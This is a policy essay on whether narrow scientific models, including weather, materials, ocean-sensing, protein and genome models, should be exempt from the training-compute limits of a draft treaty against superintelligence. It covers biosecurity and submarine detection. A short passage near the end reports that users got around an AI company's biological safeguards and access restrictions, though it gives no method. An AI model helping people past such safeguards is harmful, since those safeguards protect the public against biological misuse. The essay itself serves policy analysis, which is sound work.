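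An earlier version is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article IV* has the same limits but no list of techniques, and if the authority does not respond within thirty days, that normally counts as approval. Carve-outs need approval from two thirds of the executive council, so no single rival could block one on a council of three or more states. The research ban in *Article VIII* is broader and has no clause protecting specific applications. *Article II* already contains the presumption about superintelligence, which MIRI kept.

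### Where scientific models fall

The table applies the November limits to models with a published training-compute figure or estimate. Most of the figures are third-party estimates. The xTrimoPGLM-100B figure comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. It agrees with the calculation above, which uses the developers' own parameter and token counts. The weather model is a hypothetical example from the European Commission's guidelines.

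| Model | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | Proteins | 10^22 or more | Estimate by Epoch AI | Monitored |
| Nucleotide Transformer | DNA | 10^22 or more | Estimate by Epoch AI | Monitored |
| Galactica-120B | Text, with some biology | Over 10^23 | Estimate by Epoch AI | At least monitored |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | About 6 × 10^23 | Estimate by Epoch AI, consistent with developers' data | Monitored |
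| Largest biological runs since September 2024 | Biological data | About 10^24 | Top of the range in Epoch AI's survey | On the line |
| The Commission's weather model | Weather | 10^24 | Hypothetical | On the line |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | About 3 × 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Prohibited |

Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited and presumed to be bids for superintelligence, and the largest biological models are almost exactly at that limit. Epoch AI names Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters, as one of the largest. By the same rule of thumb, a model of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP after training on about 4.2 trillion letters of DNA. An inspector with the training records could tell whether such a model had crossed the limit, but a foreign intelligence service without them probably couldn't. It would have to detect a difference as small as that between 8 × 10^23 and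 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI finds compute much harder to estimate for biology's varied designs than for language models.

Models that predict one property of a protein, as AlphaFold does, are further below the limit. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models, which learn from sequences in general and can generate new ones, use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models. If the largest protein language models are near 10^24 FLOP, the largest specialised ones should be around 10^23, so they would need inspection but not an exemption.

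Whether the limits affect a weather or materials model depends on the size of the project. Thirty-two H100s running for three weeks would perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the amount at which monitoring starts. The same chips would need a year to reach the prohibited level. A modest research group is therefore unlikely to break the ban, but it could easily need approval from both a Chinese and an American official for its weather model.

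The separate ceiling for older models favours scientific systems built on general-purpose models over those that are clearly separate from them, which is the reverse of what a state would want if it were trying to exempt narrow science. Suppose the biological training of the cell-biology model takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft counts only the new training, so the model can go ahead with monitoring, even if the original language model took 10^25 FLOP. A genome model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^24 FLOP is prohibited, although it cannot generate text. Scher and colleagues treat older models separately because many are already public, and a treaty can't stop people using them, though it can stop them making large changes.

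### The opposite rule in American policy

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data," the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The reports covered cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

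The order was meant to address misuse, including the design of pathogens, to which a narrow model can contribute, while the MIRI draft was meant to address superintelligence. As a result, they treat the same systems very differently. A protein model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP had to be reported under the order, and the MIRI draft would allow it with approval. A chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP fell below the order's general threshold, but the MIRI draft would prohibit it. Neither rule treats narrowness as a reason for leniency. The order also required much less of developers. A reporting threshold can be low because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some paperwork.

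Epoch AI found one biological model over the order's lower threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI also found a gap in the rule, which covers only models trained "primarily" on biological data. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is below the order's general threshold, is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens. Its training data could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still be mostly non-biological. Galactica, a language model trained partly on protein and genetic databases, probably fell outside the biological rule for this reason.

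An exemption with the same wording would have the opposite gap. Developers would want their models to count as biological, and they could do this by adding DNA to the training data. A model trained on six trillion letters of DNA and four trillion tokens of ordinary text would be primarily biological by volume, but four trillion tokens is more than enough to learn to write essays and computer code. Because a majority test measures only proportions, the rule would have to exclude general text entirely or cap it at a small absolute amount.

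### What compute fails to measure

DeepSeek-V3 and a very large weather model could use the same amount of training compute and have little else in common. Compute is also a poor measure of a model's biological capabilities. Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for their potential misuse. Madani of the protein-design company Profluent told Fortune (2025) that his company's gains from scaling came mostly from training data, and that protein developers were far from running out of it.

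Compute still helps. The podcast Latent Space reports that the ESM family of protein models learned structure and function without being explicitly shown them, and that this ability grew predictably with compute. But the amount of compute a particular task needs can vary enormously. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a protein model that a group at the biotechnology company Genentech trained in 24 GPU hours (one chip running for a day). It was about as good at inferring how well protein variants function as a three-billion-parameter ESM model that had taken over 15,000 times as many GPU hours. The larger model may well be better at other tasks, but the gap in GPU hours is still much wider than the monitored range in the MIRI draft, which spans a factor of 100.

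Defenders of compute limits mostly accept this. Scholefield and colleagues quote Heim and Koessler, two researchers on AI regulation, who call compute an "initial filter" that selects models for closer study. A crude filter is acceptable if the closer study is fair and imposes little burden. Under the executive order, it at least imposed little burden. Under the MIRI draft, a project above 10^24 gets a closer look only if it applies for a carve-out, and otherwise it is banned and presumed hostile. Compute isn't accurate enough to be the basis for that decision.

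The practical harm would be small at first, because few scientific models are near the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier AI training, so the technical body might receive only a handful of applications a year. Raising the limit to 10^25 would allow all the biological models for which Epoch AI has figures, and by MIRI's count it would still have stopped about 30 general models by 2025. MIRI's drafters would object that nobody knows how much training is dangerous and that a limit set too high could be fatal. If they are right about the danger, delaying a few genome models does little harm by comparison. That is a reason for a low default limit, but not for refusing carve-outs to models that plainly cannot do anything but biology.

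### A limit that has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years, and a fixed limit would gradually stop blocking the capabilities it was meant to block. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself.

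The obvious remedy is to lower the limit, but this would hurt scientific work. A limit that started at 10^24 and fell threefold a year would drop below the training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B within six months. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^22, close to the lower bound that Epoch AI gives for ESM2-15B, which came out in 2022. Protein models would have less room under the limit because language models had become more efficient, even though protein models had become no more dangerous. Frequent revision would also make long projects hard to plan. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the limit at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months.

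MIRI proposes banning research into more efficient training so that the compute limit doesn't have to be lowered. If the ban worked, scientific models could still be trained with as much compute as the original limit allows. The ban would have to be very effective, however, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might find the next improvement without anyone noticing.

When biology models would reach a training-compute limit also depends on how fast their compute grows. In its study of the executive order, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight to ten times a year over six years. At that rate, a model trained with 10^22 operations would have successors at 10^24 in little more than two years. Villalobos and Atanasov, using a larger collection of models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found rapid growth from 2017 to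 2021 and a marked slowdown afterwards. Biologists may also use less training compute, as the Genentech group did, or shift some computation from training to use. Latent Space reports early evidence that ESMFold2, a recent protein model, gives better results when it uses more computation on each problem. Training limits don't count that computation, for protein models or for chatbots.

States could avoid much of this by keeping separate limits. The limit for general-purpose models would fall as training became more efficient, while a higher, stable limit would apply to models that were trained without general text and produce only scientific outputs. Executive Order 14110 is a precedent for setting different limits for different data, though its limit for biological data was stricter. States could also exempt projects below 10^22 FLOP without asking what they were for. That would probably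 cover most biological models, since Epoch AI finds that they typically have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and a model with one billion parameters would need about 1.7 trillion training tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP. This floor would not be permanent either, because if compute needs kept falling threefold a year, then in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 FLOP to train a language model that takes 10^24 today.

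## Weather, ocean and materials models

The third premise of the argument for exemption is that narrow systems cannot themselves cause harm on the scale that states want to deter, such as one state gaining a decisive advantage. Training compute is a poor indicator of whether a system could cause such harm, so the premise has to be judged by what particular systems do. Weather and materials models have the strongest case for meeting it. Ocean models closely resemble weather models, but they are the hardest case because some could help a navy find submarines.

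### How a machine-learned weather model works

Conventional forecasters use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Machine-learning models instead learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced ERA5 by combining historical observations with a physics-based model.

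ECMWF also runs its own machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. AIFS represents the atmosphere as temperature, wind, humidity and a few other quantities at points about 31 kilometres apart on 13 levels above the ground. It also represents surface conditions such as soil moisture. It makes a forecast in four steps.

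  1. It takes in two snapshots of the atmosphere, one from now and one from six hours ago.

  2. It condenses them onto a coarser grid of about 40,000 points and calculates how conditions will change.

  3. It expands the result back onto the original grid, which gives the predicted weather six hours from now.

  4. It treats that prediction as the new present and starts again. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast.

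ECMWF first trained AIFS to predict the weather six hours ahead, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 and minimising the squared error of each prediction against that data. Small errors grow when a model works from its own predictions, so ECMWF then trained it on chains of up to twelve predictions, or three days of weather. All the training took about three days, probably on no more than 64 chips, which would put it below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft. The finished model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one chip.

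### How good the forecasts are

AIFS became operational in February 2025, alongside ECMWF's physics-based system. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based system's for most variables at ranges of up to 15 days. It also predicts where tropical cyclones will go much better, though it tends to underestimate their strength. The physics-based system has a finer grid, with points 9 kilometres apart, and forecasters still need it for local detail.

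In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble to AIFS, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that gives users a range of possible outcomes. ECMWF (2025) said the ensemble was more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy. The second version of AIFS, launched in May 2026, also forecasts ocean waves (ECMWF, 2026). Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in wave height were about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based model.

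Google DeepMind's weather model has done especially well on hurricanes. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports preliminary results from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, who compared forecasts for 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. Google's five-day forecasts misplaced storms by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. By September 2026, Google's model was again the most accurate on storm tracks, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). But individual models can still "wildly flip" between runs, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told AFP in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026), so human specialists decide which ones to trust.

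People often doubt that these models can predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found that three of them underestimated both how often the weather would break records and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (*Beyond the record*, 2026) think this is partly because those models each produced a single forecast. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is usually less extreme than a record. The researchers therefore tested four AI ensembles on the weather of 2022, using local monthly records from 1979 to 2021. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every forecast range, though their advantage on wind shrank for the most extreme records and at longer ranges.

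AIFS still relies on ECMWF's physics-based system to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, from which each forecast starts. That may change, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts directly from the readings of satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft.

### Why a weather model cannot take on other work

Users cannot give a weather model a new task by typing a request, as they can with a chatbot. The weather model AIFS, for example, accepts only numbers for a fixed list of physical quantities at fixed points on the globe, and it outputs numbers of the same kind. Its training data included no text or computer code.

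Even changes in weather data can make the model less accurate. When ECMWF revised the physics-based system that provides the starting conditions, the first version's errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20% in tests. Clare and colleagues report that further training on the new data fixed most of the problem. A model that needs retraining after a slight change in its weather data will not unexpectedly be able to plan a cyberattack.

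Engineers can adapt weather models to related tasks. The American weather agency NOAA made one of its models by fine-tuning one of Google's, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). ECMWF researchers have extended their weather model, AIFS, to sea ice and the ocean surface, as *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes. But to make AIFS write software, they would have to replace its inputs, its outputs and nearly everything it had learned. Part of AIFS is a transformer, a design also used in language models, so its engineers' skills would be useful on other projects. The same is true of most people who train large networks, and it doesn't make the weather model dangerous.

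### Military use of forecasts

Armed forces have good reason to want better forecasts. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study of submarine detection in a warming ocean, mentions the weather's part in the defeats of the Spanish Armada and of Napoleon at Waterloo. A government planning to send troops across the Taiwan Strait would value an extra day's warning of rough seas.

The defenders would value it too, and could get the same forecasts, because ECMWF publishes them and lets anyone download its AIFS models. A state that kept a better model to itself might forecast a day or two further ahead than its rival. That could matter in a battle, but it would not let the state disarm a nuclear power, so weather models easily satisfy the third premise. Sabotaging them would also achieve little. The finished model runs on one chip, so destroying the data centre where ECMWF trained it would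 delay only the next version.

### Materials models and the dispute over their discoveries

Materials models search for new crystals, which might be useful in batteries, magnets or electronics. Google DeepMind's GNoME, which Merchant and colleagues presented in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), generates candidate crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network then estimates each candidate's energy. A crystal counts as stable if rearranging its atoms into other compounds would not lower their energy. The developers checked the most promising candidates with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation and added the results to the training data for the next round. They found 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with known materials, and about 380,000 of these remained stable when also compared with one another.

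Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni and colleagues described in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), turns a random arrangement of atoms into a crystal that should have a property the user specifies. In one test, the developers asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the model's suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured about 169 gigapascals.

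Chemists have disputed how many of these predictions are useful and whether laboratory work has confirmed them. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and many contained scarce radioactive elements. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

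They traced much of the problem to disorder. The models usually assign one particular element to each position in a crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. A model can therefore predict an apparently new compound that is a known disordered compound described as an ordered one. Juelsholt (2025) made the same objection to MatterGen's tantalum compound, arguing that chemists had known the disordered form for decades and that it was in the model's training data.

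The case for exempting materials models depends little on whether the critics or the developers are right. If the critics are right, the models are less useful than their developers hoped, and also less threatening. Even if the developers are right, somebody still has to make each material, test it and work out how to manufacture it, which usually takes years. The results could include better armour, magnets or infrared detectors, but rivals can usually match such gradual gains. Materials models, like weather models, also can't do unrelated work. MatterGen accepts requests only for the chemical and physical properties on which its developers trained it.

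States that no longer test nuclear weapons rely on simulations to maintain them, and a neural network can learn to imitate a slow simulation at much greater speed. GNoME and MatterGen offer little help with this because they deal with undisturbed crystals, not matter under the extreme conditions inside a weapon. But a weapons laboratory could train a specialised model on its own secret data, and that model would be narrow by any definition. It probably wouldn't give an established nuclear power the means to disarm another, but no rival would agree to protect it as science. An exemption for materials models should therefore exclude models trained on weapons data, even if they use the same methods as exempt models.

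### The transparent ocean

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy because they are so hard to find. A country that lost its missile silos and bomber bases in a surprise attack could still retaliate from the sea. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the submarine-finder that Hendrycks mentioned in his interview as a "transparent ocean", one of the possible superweapons that could erode mutual assured destruction. The paper suggests that advanced AI might make this possible, but much more specialised models could do a good deal of the work of finding submarines.

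Light and radar penetrate at most about 100 metres of seawater, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound, which can travel for hundreds of kilometres. *Climate Change and Military Power* explains that the way sound travels depends on the water's temperature and salinity, and that a submarine can hide from a ship's sonar in shadow zones. A model much like AIFS, but trained on conditions below the surface, could help a navy predict how far a submarine's noise would carry. Another model could separate that noise from the sounds of ships, waves and whales, and a third could combine faint signals from many sensors into a track. A navy could train all of them on ocean and sonar data, without any text.

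China is trying to build a network of this kind. *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, describes its "Transparent Ocean" programme. Sensors on the seabed, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites would send data to an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Much of this is still at the research and prototype stage. Horowitz doubts that the ocean will become fully transparent, because underwater communication is so difficult, but he considers the programme a clear long-term threat to American undersea superiority. Two US Navy officers at the commission's hearing also described the problem as a shrinking margin of stealth in key areas, not a fully transparent ocean (IANS, 2026).

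In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies most often expected to expose submarines and judged it highly unlikely that any of them will threaten ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs) in the coming decades. In the abstract of a talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he argued that quantum sensors and more advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. The one approach he found promising was using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for submarines without emitting sound, though even there the published results point to gradual improvement.

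Sanchez's conclusion is reassuring about submarines, but his review complicates the case for exemption because the only technology in it that makes submarines easier to find is a narrow AI system. He had to rely on unclassified research, so he could not rule out that some navy has done better in secret.

Other analysts expect more. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study of the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that keeping missile submarines hidden "may be insuperable". David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's in London, thinks the ocean is already becoming transparent to machines. The most dramatic claim comes from a Chinese defence-industry study, which Chen reported in the South China Morning Post under the title *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggested that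 the claim might be best seen as psychological warfare.

Even a 95% chance of finding each submarine might not be enough to disarm a large fleet. If a country has n submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent chance p of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is p^n. With ten submarines and a p of 95%, that is about 60%, leaving the attacker with about a 40% risk of nuclear retaliation. If p is 50%, the chance of finding all ten is less than one in a thousand. The attacker would also have to find the submarines at nearly the same time and destroy them before they could fire. But the chances may not be independent, since one design flaw could expose every submarine of that type. A country such as Britain, which usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, is also much less protected by numbers.

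Ocean warming may make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* used simulations to compare 1970–1999 with projections for 2070–2099. In most of the areas studied, warming shortened the distance at which a navy could detect a submarine by sound. The paper also reports that people with experience in submarine operations do not take the idea of a transparent ocean seriously. Sanchez therefore seems to have the better case for the next couple of decades, though the Australian study's warning about the 2050s is harder to dismiss.

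*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the mere impression that an enemy could locate nuclear submarines might undermine deterrence. A government that believed the Chinese figure might build more missiles or put its existing ones on higher alert. It would also have a motive to sabotage the project, whether or not the system worked.

An exemption based on narrowness alone would protect such a project, so the third premise fails for narrow systems as a class. Advocates can fix this by also requiring that an exempt system pose no serious threat to nuclear forces. They would then have to decide which ocean models meet that requirement. Excluding all of them would be a mistake, because fishing fleets, shipping companies and climate scientists need ocean forecasts. These forecasts also help both sides in submarine warfare, since a captain who knows the water temperature can find better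 places to hide.

A more sensible line would separate models of the ocean from models that detect objects in it. Forecasts of waves, currents, temperature and salinity could be exempt, especially if their owners publish them, but not models that classify sonar recordings or combine data from a submarine-tracking network. The training data would be a better guide than the owner's identity. Horowitz notes that Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are doing some of the research for the Transparent Ocean programme, but scientists at either could also be running an ordinary ocean model. A civilian group could show an inspector that its data contained only measurements of the ocean, many of which are public. A navy with a sonar classifier would probably not apply for an exemption, since it would have to show a rival what it had been recording.

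## Protein and genome models and their biological hazards

A navy's sonar recordings have few civilian uses, so training a model on them is good evidence of its purpose. Biological data are less revealing, because a group working on a vaccine and a group working on a weapon could want the same measurements of the same virus. People worry about two kinds of users of biological models: terrorists who get hold of somebody else's model, and governments that build their own. Most of the public evidence is about the terrorists, although deterrent threats can only influence the governments.

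### Predicting, designing and making

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, called amino acids. It learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and placed in a public archive, according to the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). One of its main clues comes from evolution, because two positions in a protein that tend to change together from species to species probably touch when the protein folds. A chemist can use the predicted shape to see where a drug might attach, but not to tell whether the protein would make anybody ill.

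Protein design tools start from what a researcher wants a protein to do, such as stick to a particular virus, and propose one that might do it. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, refines a random arrangement step by step into a plausible structure, much as MatterGen does with crystals. The university released RFdiffusion's third version as open-source software in December 2025. It is about ten times faster than the second, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a survey by the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative.

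ESM3 learned by filling in hidden parts of proteins' sequences, structures and functions, so a user can supply a few parts and let the model complete the rest. Its developers, Hayes and colleagues, used it to create a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one, though they needed two rounds of laboratory tests. Such testing is normal because AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large panel of experts, but the tools still save time because researchers can test designs faster than they can invent them.

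Genome models work on DNA. The original Evo model has seven billion parameters and learned from 2.7 million microbial genomes, one letter at a time, as *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes. Its successor, Evo 2, also learned from the genomes of plants, animals and other complex life. To estimate whether a mutation is harmful, a researcher can compare how probable the model finds the sequence with and without it:

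score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means the mutated sequence looks unlike sequences that have survived evolution, which suggests the mutation is damaging. The model can also generate new DNA, one letter at a time.

Designing a working genome is much harder than designing a protein. McCarty points out in *AI-Designed Phages* that a protein is self-contained, while even the simplest genomes consist of several genes. A virus also has to copy itself, package its genome and suit its host. *From prompts to genomes* warns that a model can write a fluent sequence that meets none of these requirements.

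None of these models makes anything physical. Somebody still has to obtain the DNA, get living cells to use it, and find out whether the result behaves as predicted. Designing usually takes more expertise than predicting, and making a working organism takes practical skill that the models' output does not provide. The National Academies found that AI tools do not necessarily make producing the organism easier, though automated laboratories might. OpenAI's GPT-5 has designed and run 36,000 experiments in a laboratory operated by Ginkgo Bioworks. But the experts NTI interviewed said such laboratories can still only automate particular workflows and cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

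### The bacteriophage experiment

*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll, Li and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute (2026), provides the best evidence on the whole process, from computer to living virus. The team first released the work in 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria. The team used the phage ΦX174 as a template. Its genome was the first DNA genome to be sequenced, in 1977, and biologists know it well enough to recognise what is new in a variant.

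The researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate thousands of genomes, then picked the most promising with computer checks. They synthesised nearly 300 and tested them in bacteria. Sixteen (about 5%) produced viable viruses. According to King and colleagues, the new phages differed from all known natural ones but infected only their intended host. The chemical information service CAS notes that a mixture of them also killed strains of *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to the template, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do.

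Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy at Waikato University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages had acquired mutations. These mutations had apparently helped complete the designs, so it is unclear how many would have worked exactly as generated. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, considered the biological risk lower than that of ordinary language models because the team had to test each genome in the laboratory and most failed.

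Larger genomes would be harder still. CAS expects the number of designs that researchers must build and test to rise much faster than computing costs as genomes get longer. For example, if a genome three times as long were like three small genomes, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that all three worked would be 0.05^3, or one in 8,000. Real genomes don't divide so neatly, and better models will improve the odds. But a failure rate anywhere near this would be a much bigger obstacle for a small group than for a government with several well-staffed laboratories.

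One of the main findings of a National Academies committee in March 2025 was that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and that no data suitable for training one were known to exist. The experiment made both conclusions out of date within the year for viruses that infect bacteria. The committee had recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which particular advances would trigger a fresh assessment. One trigger was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce. The experiment succeeded in only 16 of 300 attempts, which is hardly predictable, but it is close enough to the trigger that the assessment is due.

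Nobody has publicly shown that a model can do the same for a virus that infects people. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* summarises a commentary published with the study, in which Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University argued that the ability to compose viral genomes has arrived before the means to govern it. They oppose generating the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, because existing vaccines and drugs might not contain the resulting viruses.

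### What the wider assessments found

The National Academies' other findings have held up better. Their committee judged that existing tools could design toxins, but these would probably threaten people locally and could not cause an epidemic. It thought some tools might predict particular features linked to a pathogen's virulence, but data were scarce and the interactions were too complex to model well. A year later, NTI reported that the tools had steadily improved but had not fundamentally changed. Biological models were still poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations and unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and specialised tools often outperformed the large, broadly trained ones.

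RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the broadest survey, the Global Risk Index of September 2025. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the researchers collected 1,131 tools and sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then scored 57 of the most advanced for misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and how easily people could obtain them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools received a red rating, meaning high concern, and 15 an amber one, meaning that they needed a closer look. The remaining 29 called for no immediate action.

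A red rating is a reason to examine a tool and doesn't mean that anyone could make a weapon with it. The 23% figure for red tools covers only the 57 that the researchers selected for being advanced, so it is little guide to the other thousand or so. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders can't check the scores either, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names is reasonable, since a public list could help people looking for dangerous tools, but it means that a government could not use the published index to decide which of a rival's models to worry about.

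*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, questions whether a tool has a fixed level of risk. It rates protein design as a moderate risk in general but a leading concern when the user also has access to DNA synthesis. By that reasoning, the same model is more dangerous in a national weapons laboratory than in a hospital. An inspector who examined only the model would miss most of that difference.

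All these assessments rest on limited evidence. The National Academies found little empirical research on the risks of biological tools. Researchers avoid the most informative experiments partly because making a dangerous organism to see whether it works could break the law. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments also often classify the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. The public record is therefore weakest on how much these models would help a government that already had experts and laboratories, which is the question that matters for deterrent threats.

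### Safeguards and how well they last

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* distinguishes safeguards built into a tool from managed access, which limits who can use it. Few developers have done either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Of the 13 tools rated red in the Global Risk Index, eight (61.5%) were fully open source.

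The most common built-in safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that King's team excluded viruses that cause disease in people, and Inglesby and Hanke recommend that other developers exclude sensitive viral sequences too. This probably makes a model worse at the excluded subject, since these models generalise poorly. But the protection may not last once a developer publishes the weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an association of leading AI companies, warns that users may be able to recover part of what developers removed. Excluding data can also hinder scientists who develop vaccines, because they need models that work well on the viruses they are fighting.

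Under managed access, a developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and for what. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* outlines a framework with risk levels, access tiers and checks that users are legitimate. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, its protein-design model, to selected researchers, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology, only through a trusted-access programme. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that pharmaceutical companies already keep many of their tools and data private, and that she was more worried about open tools from universities. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she proposed large public projects to gather biological data that would let only legitimate scientists use the most sensitive sets.

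Managed access can fail as well. Anthropic limited its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview to vetted cybersecurity partners in April 2026, but reports of unauthorised access followed within days, according to NTI. In September Anthropic reported that some people had got around its biological safeguards and regional restrictions. These people were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes. An owner can close such a gap once it finds one, but Zakaria stresses that nobody can recall an open model after people around the world have copied it.

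Screening DNA orders is a further safeguard. Most people who want synthetic DNA order it from a company, and many companies check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that the screening software missed some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins, and providers then improved it. The Frontier Model Forum says that upgraded software now detects some AI-reworked sequences, but that screeners will have to keep adapting. In November 2026 the White House required everyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that this policy places the duty on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

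These measures are well suited to stopping a small group that depends on others for its models and DNA. They would barely slow a government, which can train a model on its own data and synthesise its own DNA. Some of them would also make rival governments more suspicious. NTI observes that private models are harder to misuse but outsiders know less about what they can do. A Chinese institute that withheld its best genome model to keep it from terrorists would be acting responsibly, yet American intelligence officers might see only a secret biological programme. An exemption would therefore need to let a rival examine a model without requiring its owner to publish it.

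### How general-purpose models compare

General-purpose models, by contrast, contribute to biological danger mostly by explaining and troubleshooting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It is less clear whether such advice helps beginners with real laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 5.2% of novices with language models from mid-2025 completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

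NTI takes this result as a sign that practical know-how, which people mostly learn by doing the work, was still a major barrier in mid-2025. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since so few people in either group finished, and the models have improved a lot since then. Another study NTI cites found that AI helped substantially with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Together, the two results suggest that AI has so far helped more with planning and design than with laboratory work. The phage experiment suggests the same about genome models.

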